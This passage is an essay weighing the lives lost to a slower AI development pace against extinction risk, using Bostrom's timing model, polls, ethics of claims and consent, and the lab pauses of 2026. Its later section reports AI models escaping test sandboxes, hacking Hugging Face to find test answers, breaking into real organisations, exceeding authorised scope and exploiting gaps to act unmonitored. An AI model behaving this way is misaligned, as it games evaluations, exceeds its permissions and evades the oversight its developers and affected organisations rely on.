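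At 20, Pierson learned that she carries a mutation that makes breast, ovarian and other cancers much more likely. Her mother, who has it too, got breast cancer at 45. Pierson is now 35, and by 40 carriers have a one in four risk of breast cancer, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries, which immediately brought on menopause and ended her chance of conceiving naturally. A better treatment would come too late to spare her that operation, so she has already lost some of what AI medicine might offer.

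She also knows the case for speed from its best-known advocate, Dario Amodei. He was working on early cancer detection when they met 15 years ago, and he became her mentor. She quotes his forecast of very rapid medical progress, including a possible 95 per cent cut in cancer deaths.

Pierson doubts a cure for cancer is near. A chess program can play against itself endlessly with exact results, but data about cancer are finite, trials take years, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. Most AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. She thinks doctors and scientists have yet to make full use of existing tools, such as AlphaFold and programs that read scans as well as radiologists do.

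Pierson worries mainly that general models affect much more than medicine, and that institutions aren't ready for them. Her example is Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it stopped the model from answering most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than older, weaker models. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. So a hurried release can also delay medical benefits, if developers have to add crude safeguards afterwards.

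Pierson's doubts about a cure are a weaker reason for delay than they seem. As with the Alzheimer's drug, delaying AI by a year still delays a treatment that needs long trials by a year. But the doubts affect who would lose from the slowdown. If the first drugs from general models arrive in about 2037, Pierson will be 46, and many carriers her age will already have had cancer or preventive surgery. A carrier who is 20 today will be 31, with more to lose from another year's wait. When Pierson accepts the risk of a slower cure, she also accepts it for younger carriers, which anyone persuaded by Andreessen's argument would object to.

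People who want faster AI use the phrase "invisible graveyard" for those it could have saved, according to Tristan Harris in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, thinks the phrase makes anyone who wants to slow AI down look as if they are letting people die, and he questions whether AI can cure cancer at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has lost his mother, an aunt and two close friends to cancer. He wants AI that understands biology as soon as possible, but he points out in *F Cancer* that some obstacles are commercial. For example, companies earn little from new antibiotics because doctors have to use them sparingly. Amodei, whose father died shortly before researchers found a cure for his disease, expects far more from AI. Bereaved people disagree about this too, and a few personal stories can't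 show what people alive today want as a whole.

### Polls on the pace of AI

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

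A week earlier, YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of them wanted to stop AI completely, but they did want to slow it down. They wanted this despite expecting medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI, and despite its widespread use. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of adults use AI chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024.

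In a poll for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 22 per cent thought AI was advancing at about the right pace and 1 per cent thought it was too slow. Across these polls, 1 to 8 per cent of Americans want AI to go faster.

Older people have the most to gain from faster AI development, so one might expect them to favor it most. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives AP-NORC's figures by age, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked each generation how concerned they were about AI. An earlier YouGov poll asked about the end of the human race from any cause.

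| Poll | Answer | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| Economist/YouGov, May to June 2026 | AI is moving at about the right pace | 28% (under 45) | 18% (45 and over) |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 39% (born 1981–96) | 31% (born 1928–45) |
| YouGov, older poll | At least somewhat concerned about human extinction | 62% (under 30) | 29% (65 and over) |

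Older people seem a little more relaxed about AI in the first and third rows but less so in the second, and CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age. Most of these gaps are small for polls of this size. In a sample like CBS's, two groups that each made up a fifth of respondents would have to differ by about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Attitudes are also changing. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of warming to it, young adults most of all.

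The age gap in concern about extinction is much too large to be due to chance. Part of it comes from different beliefs about the risk, since 30 per cent of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, against 13 per cent of those 65 and over. But YouGov found a wider gap in concern than in belief, as one would expect if people worry more about a disaster that would take more years of life from them.

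### What "too fast" leaves out

People who answer "too fast" may fear different things. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, though he also brought up the film *Terminator*. In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Someone who wants a slowdown to protect drivers might not want one that delays a cancer drug.

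None of these results measures how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept for a cure or a longer life, which Bostrom's and Jones's models need as an input. Häggström guesses that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, wouldn't answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, but would ask what the researcher had been smoking. He may be right, but a person who finds the question absurd can still have preferences about the trade-off.

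Health researchers can measure such preferences by offering a patient a choice between a year in their present health and a shorter time in excellent health, then reducing the shorter time until the patient changes their answer. In the study of hospital patients over 80 that Bostrom cites, the relatives and friends who would make decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. Healthy people may misjudge how much risk the dying would accept just as badly, so a useful survey would have to include many old and sick people.

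A similar survey about AI could offer respondents a treatment that doubles their remaining life but carries a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies, and then vary both numbers. It could also separate the fear of dying from the wish for humanity to continue. One participant in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was sure they would call it catastrophic, although nobody's life would be any shorter. Another participant replied that Schubert and colleagues had found that people don't judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Answers to such questions seem to depend a lot on how researchers word them.

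Bostrom gives more reasons why people may say they want something other than what would be best for them. They may have mistaken beliefs about the risk or about how good life after a launch would be, or they may give the answer that sounds respectable. But some of his reasons involve no mistake. A grandmother who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast because she fears for her grandson is knowingly putting his safety ahead of her own life expectancy.

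The polls above are also all American, and Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity. In Jones's model, poor people have more reason than rich ones to accept AI's risks for the sake of growth, so polls in the United States may not reflect opinion in Nigeria or Bangladesh.

### Why a woman of 86 and a man of 38 might disagree

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date is different for different people. His timing rule also works for one person at a time. Suppose somebody cares only about their own life expectancy, research cuts the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, and a successful launch would give them the 1,400 years he assumes. They should want to launch once the risk has fallen to

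(*m* − 0.0007)/(*m* + 0.105)

where *m* is their own yearly chance of dying. The table assumes that this chance is 2 per cent at 70 and doubles every eight years. The last row is for someone with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat, who will probably die within three to four years.

| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Would launch today if the AI risk were below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
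|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 16 years |
| Aged 54 | 0.5% | 4% | 8 years |
| Aged 70 | 2% | 15% | 1½ years |
| Aged 86 | 8% | 43% | None |
| Any age, with the lung disease | 18% | 63% | None |

The waits account for each person's death rate rising with age. The calculation overstates the 86-year-old's prospects, because it assumes that rejuvenation works on launch day. If it took ten years to reach patients, she would have about a 28 per cent chance of living to get it.

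Bostrom puts the median age of the world's population at a little over 30. On these assumptions, a person of 31 would wait about 19 years, and even among adults the middle voter, in their early forties, would wait about 14. With real death rates, the wait that gives people alive today the most years on average is about ten years. So if everyone voted to maximise their own life expectancy, they would choose a longer wait than the one that maximises the average, because most voters are young but deaths are concentrated among the old. AP-NORC's age gap fits this pattern, though the Economist's doesn't.

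### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom makes a moral argument for giving the old and the sick extra weight in this conflict. Suppose a year's delay would take eight expected years of life from a sick woman and add ten to a healthy man. If every year counts equally, the delay is better by two years. But on a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. If each of the woman's years counted one and a half times, her loss would count as twelve years and the delay would be worse. People with poor lives also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick may not live until the odds improve.

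Bostrom thinks that poor people are, on average, no better able to wait than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is much smaller when measured by the years people now living have left, but it doesn't close. The world's poor therefore probably have less time left than the rich, as well as worse lives, and both facts strengthen the prioritarian case for speed.

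That case also depends on whether an old person counts as worse off than a young one. Bostrom considers four ways of judging:

| What makes someone unlucky | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, people now around 80 | Earlier |
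| Dying before about 70 | The young | Much later |

People around 80 fare worst in the third row because a child today can expect decades of medical progress and someone aged 100 has already had a long life. The pattern is harder to work out in poor countries because so many babies die there.

Bostrom rejects the second row with an example. A boy of 10 and a man of 20 have a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the boy has the stronger claim just because he has lived less. That seems right, but both would die at 30 without the drug, so the example doesn't settle how to compare a child who might die at 10 with a woman who has already reached 86.

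The fourth row is the "full cup" view, which favours a much later launch. On this view, the long lives that AI might bring would lose most of their value, though better health and greater wealth would still count. The young would count as worse off because they haven't yet reached 70, and a failed launch would take from them the years that matter. A delay would also do less harm, because fewer than half of the people who died of noncommunicable diseases in 2021 were under 70, according to WHO figures, and the other deaths would hardly count.

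Bostrom replies that AI medicine would remove what makes old age hard, but this doesn't answer the "fair innings" view, which the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams discussed long before the debate about AI timing. On this view, the years after 70 may be very good, but people who die before reaching a normal lifespan miss their fair share of life, so those who haven't reached it should come first when healthcare is scarce. A supporter could agree that a healthy woman of 86 would enjoy another century and still object to risking a ten-year-old's life to get it for her.

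The fair innings argument is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as a normal lifespan. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, the fair share would presumably rise too. By today's lifespans, the woman of 86 has had her fair share, but if a successful launch made lives much longer, everyone who died just before it, at any age, would seem to have been denied theirs. Someone who judges by today's lifespans therefore has a reason to protect the child first, while someone who judges by the lifespans AI might bring has a reason to hurry for both the child and the woman.

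### Grandparents and grandchildren

Bostrom thinks old people's wish to wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly cancels out young people's wish to hurry for their elders' sake. He says it is unclear whether the old or the young have more friends who care about them.

As a small correction, he adds that if policy gives extra weight to the old because they are worse off, it also gives extra weight to the people they care about, who are mostly younger. This favours a slightly later launch.

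Even if a grandmother and her granddaughter love each other equally, their interests cancel out only if each has about as much at stake. Suppose the grandmother is 86, the girl is ten, and waiting a year to launch cuts the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. If success means 1,400 years of life, the grandmother loses about 63 expected years by waiting and the girl gains about 29. If they care about each other as much as about themselves, both should want to launch now. If success adds only ten years to each life, the grandmother loses about two months by waiting and the girl gains almost two years, so both should want to wait. Whether family affection favours speed or caution therefore depends on which of them has more at stake, and that depends on how good AI medicine turns out to be.

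Häggström objects that this part of Bostrom's paper covers only people who are alive. Häggström cares about future generations, and so may a grandmother who hopes for great-grandchildren. Future generations can't return the affection, so nothing on their side cancels it out.

### One patient's claim against everyone else's

The calculations so far add up years across people, and many philosophers think that is the wrong way to settle conflicts like this. They hold that each person affected by a choice has a claim, which is stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose, and that the right choice makes the strongest individual complaint as small as possible. On this view, one person's death outweighs any number of other people's headaches. One version, contractualism, requires that a policy be justifiable to each person it affects. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015)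 defends judging a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows whom it will harm.

The woman of 58 will die of kidney disease this year unless a company releases a finished AI system that can provide a cure, which would give her another 27 years. Suppose again that the launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if it happens now and an 18 per cent chance if it happens in a year. Launching now gives her an 80 per cent chance of those 27 years, or about 22 years on average. A healthy girl of ten, who can expect to live another 75 years, loses 2 per cent of them, or a year and a half, if the company launches now instead of waiting a year. The woman's claim is far stronger, and it would still be stronger if the wait removed the whole 20 per cent risk, because the girl would then gain only 15 expected years.

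That result is a reason to doubt the method. If claims may not be added together, one dying patient's claim would justify exposing 8.2 billion people to an extra two-percentage-point risk of death, or 164 million expected deaths. Many philosophers who reason about claims avoid such results by adding claims together when the competing claims are similar enough in kind. An early death for the patient and a risk of early death for everyone else are probably similar enough, in which case the choice depends on the totals.

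The claims look different if governments slow the training of models whose cures are more than ten years away. Nobody can yet say who would die in the extra year before a cure. A healthy man of 50 might have at most a one in 200 chance of being among them, and if he would lose 27 years, his expected loss is at most about seven weeks. A two-point reduction in the risk of extinction is worth about eight months to him, so he has no complaint against the delay, and neither do most people like him. Comparing claims therefore supports the dying patient most strongly when a finished system is unused, which is also when Bostrom thinks a short pause does most for safety.

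Philosophers who compare claims disagree about risks that are tiny for each person but certain to kill somebody. If a million people take a painkiller like Vioxx and each has a one in 10,000 chance of dying from it, Frick would consider each patient's small risk, while his opponents would consider the very strong complaints of the hundred or so people who will die. The dispute matters for approving drugs but makes almost no difference to the risk of extinction, because either everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that somebody dies is the same as each person's chance of dying.

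Many people also think that a claim not to be harmed is stronger than a claim to be helped. That would favour the girl, whom a launch might kill, over the patient, whom a launch might save. But a government that stops a company from releasing a cure does more than fail to help, like the man who turns back somebody else's lifeboat. The patient has a much stronger complaint against that government than against a company that never built the system.

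### Asking people first

A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent does wrong even if the operation was a good bet. Häggström applies this to AI. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, which even he finds a bit much, but that it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before the most momentous act in history. He objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. If Bostrom's defenders say that people are confused about what they really want, Häggström calls that paternalism. He rejects paternalism that would pursue much longer lives for people at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone, though he doesn't reject all paternalism.

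Bostrom thinks the decision will probably be made through processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how to nudge them. That forecast may be realistic, but it doesn't answer Häggström's claim about what the people in charge ought to do.

The consent would also have to be informed, and children couldn't consent at all. Nobody could accurately tell volunteers for COVID-19 challenge trials what they were agreeing to, and people asked to approve a superintelligence would know far less, because experts' estimates of the risk run from almost nothing to near certainty.

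The usual reply is that nobody consents to a delay either. The woman with kidney disease never agreed to die so that researchers could have another year. If launching without a vote is wrong because it risks people's lives without their consent, a worldwide ban without a vote seems wrong for the same reason.

The reply has some force, but medical ethics doesn't treat the two cases alike. A surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain, because people have a right not to have risks forced on their bodies. Patients do have a strong complaint against anyone who stops them from accepting a risk themselves. Some countries let dying patients take unapproved drugs for this reason, and they could do the same with drugs that AI has already designed. But the woman can consent only for herself, and launching a superintelligence would risk everyone else's life too.

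A vote wouldn't fully protect her, because the healthy would outnumber the dying. But if the vote required a solid majority in favour, Americans at least would probably reject both an immediate launch and a permanent ban, since most think AI is moving too fast and very few want to stop it. People who vote to wait can vote again a year later, which they couldn't do after a launch that killed them, though some of those who lose the first vote will have died by the second.

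## The AI slowdowns of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to stop some of their own work, usually for a few weeks, and kept selling the models they had already released. Nobody held a vote on these slowdowns. They were small, but they make it possible to ask what a real slowdown postponed, and for whom.

### What stopped

OpenAI's August pause followed an attack by its own models. In July the company was testing how well two of them could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026), a Russian report. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts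 tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run was also on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Smaller training runs continued, partly so that researchers could try out new safeguards. One safeguard, monitoring the models, will continue after the pause. It takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves use, and OpenAI can't use that power for anything else.

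Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

On 20 September OpenAI stopped again, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and restricted their use inside the company. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from their test environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after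 security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found an exploit that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI also held back a model it had already built. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra existed by 30 November. 凤凰网's Chinese article *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) contrasts it with models OpenAI hasn't made public, which implies that people can already use it, but gives no release date. If it was public by then, users waited at most two months for a successor.

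Anthropic made its longest delay to training in November, when it had planned to begin pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead, at least six weeks late. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it gets better at detecting misuse.

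| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the run until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests, released models |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments, outside hacking tests | Several weeks for the environments | Other training, released models |
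| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Security tests, released models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Shelved, with a successor by 30 November | Earlier Astra model |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks; no end date for releases | Safety work, models released by 9 November |

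Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic probably did delay something, because it mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk. But only Anthropic knows how far its schedule slipped, so it is hard to say how long any benefit was postponed.

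AI improved quickly in 2026 despite the pauses. OpenAI now publishes its models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text, so lower is better. By 凤凰网's account, OpenAI's score fell by less than 0.10 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the end of 2025, to no lower than 0.89. It then fell to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model has reached 0.73. The score might have fallen further without the pauses, but patients in December 2026 had access to better models than anyone had a year earlier.

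### Amodei's "extra year or two"

Amodei (2026) has asked for a much longer delay than any of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he gives as reasons that AI had started to speed up the building of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

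He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. By 2026 he saw current models as a "gold mine" for such research. He believes that if slowing down gave people "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, and researchers used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies,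 partly by limiting its access to advanced chips.

Amodei recognizes that delaying AI can cause losses. He opens his essay with the cures he expects from AI, his father's death, and his own early cancer, which doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Not building AI, he writes, would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In the second part, published on 30 November, he again calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and lists AI's benefits among his reasons. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage.

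So he uses the benefits as an argument against a halt and accepts that some will arrive later. On his forecast of cures, and with full pass-through, a one-year delay leads to 31 million deaths and a two-year delay to 62 million, or 0.76 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only lives, anyone who thinks a two-year delay would cut the chance of extinction by a percentage point should support him, and he evidently expects a bigger cut. Anyone who puts AI's total risk of extinction below half a point should reject the delay even if it removed all of that risk.

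Several readers thought Amodei had asked for too little. Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six generations of models between the start of self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each would add twelve weeks in total. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

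Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants an early pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international deal. His disagreement with Amodei matters a great deal to people who are old or ill now. A one-year delay at the end of a ten-year wait for a cure affects a small share of them, but nearly all of them could die during a delay of many years.

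### What patients and doctors kept

A Townhall columnist made the strongest claim that the September proposal harms patients, warning of missed insights, later diagnoses and tools kept from people who want them. That harm would occur only if someone held back medical tools or the general models that doctors and scientists use. None of the pauses withdrew an authorised medical device or stopped a drug trial. The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in the same month as OpenAI's 11-day pause.

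The column itself lists medical AI that arrived in September. The FDA authorised Queen of Hearts, a program that recognises heart attacks that standard electrocardiogram readings miss. Google released AlphaGenome, a free research tool that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. Days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic announced a partnership with OpenEvidence to address doctor shortages in 100 countries. The column also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in healthcare, but hospitals can adopt existing tools whether or not a company is training a new model.

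Delays to general models could have done harm. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, which probably gave up a large part of its lead. A biologist who would have used Mythos in March had to use a weaker model for a few months. The crude biology safeguards on Fable 5, and its shutdown, may have hindered cancer researchers more directly. GPT-6.1 Astra might have helped a laboratory that was already using OpenAI's models to look for antibiotics. But the columnist names no patient, drug or trial that any of this delayed. At rentosertib's pace, a drug from a project that started late in 2026 would reach patients around 2037, when nobody could notice a three-week delay.

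Someone who takes invisible losses seriously can still put an upper limit on them. If mature AI medicine would prevent 30 per cent of deaths, and a day's delay in AI delays treatment by a day, each day of delay would lead to about 51,000 more deaths. If every developer in the world had stopped all its work, that would be 560,000 deaths for OpenAI's 11 days and 2.1 million for Anthropic's six weeks.

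OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in August, but the industry as a whole never stopped. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The six weeks Anthropic lost delayed a cure for Alzheimer's disease only if Anthropic would otherwise have been the first to build the system that cures it. Even then, the delay was at most six weeks, and shorter if a rival such as Google was close behind.

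A lone pause also does less for safety, for the same reason. If Google's models carry the same dangers, those dangers remain when Anthropic pauses. The pause does reduce the danger from Anthropic's own models, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a single company. Even the full 2.1 million deaths would be worth accepting if the six weeks cut the chance of everyone dying by one in 3,800. We can only guess whether securing one company's systems would achieve that much, but it doesn't seem absurd after the incidents of that summer.

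### Objections from officials and investors

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". He also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Trump's objection assumes that American AI as a whole would slow while China's didn't, but neither country slowed as a whole in 2026. The Chinese complaint is mainly about the chip restrictions Amodei favours. These slow AI in China and might delay benefits for Chinese patients, but they have little to do with the companies' pauses.

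Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objected to the legal speed limit, arguing that only large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply and that the officials enforcing it could have bad motives. If he is right, patients might lose a cure that a small company would have found. But a waiting period for frontier models would mostly affect companies that are already large.

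In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. These losses fall on shareholders, while customers who switch to a rival's equally good model lose very little. Investors don't seem to have minded the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although the essay doesn't explain the whole rise, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

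A pause would cause an economy-wide loss only if the whole industry stopped. If every AI developer had paused for six weeks, and AI were going to raise economic growth from 2 to 3.5 per cent a year, output would end up about 0.17 per cent below its path without the pause. If AI were going to raise growth to 10 per cent, the shortfall would be about 0.9 per cent. Catch-up after the pause could shrink either figure.

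### Whether a pause could become permanent

All these calculations assume that work resumes. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development, a move to less cooperative countries, and a dangerous leap in AI capability when the pause ends, because chips and algorithms improved in the meantime. He separately warns that a strict worldwide ban could become permanent.

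In 2026 competitors openly continued developing AI during the slowdowns. A sudden leap in capabilities after a pause is a more serious worry now than it was in 2023, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that stops pretraining for six weeks but keeps using AI to improve its methods could quickly make up the time. That would be good for anyone waiting for a cure, but it would leave less time to study each new model.

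Two older cases help test wolajacy's fear that a pause would end the investment surge and bring on an AI winter, and Katja Grace's reply that people wouldn't forget something so valuable.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or carried genes from tumour viruses. Scientists largely complied. The letter also called for an international meeting, which was held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Researchers there agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

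Genetic engineering recovered easily from its moratorium. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and the FDA approved it in 1982. The rules that replaced the moratorium still hindered some research. A Harvard team took its insulin experiments to a high-security British laboratory in 1978, while its rivals at Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically. People with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so any delay in getting a better product probably killed very few of them.

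This supports Grace's argument but hardly tests wolajacy's. The moratorium lasted about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment and affected university scientists with public grants. Genentech was founded in 1976, so there was no surge of private investment that the pause could have ended.

American nuclear power did depend on large investments. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but later cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. Licensing then resumed, but utilities ordered no new reactors for nearly thirty years. Companies later built two in Georgia, but finished them about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost, partly because the industry was out of practice.

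People still knew what reactors were for, so Grace's reason for expecting a restart wasn't enough in this case. But the licensing pause didn't cause the collapse, which had begun years earlier. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, interest rates had risen, and reactors kept costing more than planned. France kept building reactors, so humanity never lost the technology, and Americans later got it back. But some Americans who lived near coal plants probably died in the meantime because their utilities had stopped building reactors. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide.

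AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make a restart more likely. A reactor takes years to earn anything and competes with coal and gas, while an AI company can sell a model soon after training it. In 2026 companies kept selling older models during every pause, so they had money to resume. Anthropic made a record-breaking stock market debut after disclosing its delay. This is good evidence that a six-week pause would not cause an AI winter, but weak evidence about a ten-year pause, during which chips would become obsolete, researchers would change careers and investors would want to put their money elsewhere.

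How a pause is meant to end also matters. The Asilomar meeting gave the 1974 moratorium a date by which people had to decide. OpenAI's September pause ended once the company was satisfied with its repairs, and Anthropic will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. Amodei opposes pausing partly because of what China might do, so an answer would show how much weight he gives to cures that a long pause would deny to people now alive.

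OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to a pause without an end. The company wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would let developers pass each threshold only after they show that their safeguards are good enough. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can monitor the models, but OpenAI also writes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that trend continues, developers might never pass. A woman with Alzheimer's disease could still use every model below the threshold, and would miss out on a cure only if finding it required a model above the threshold.
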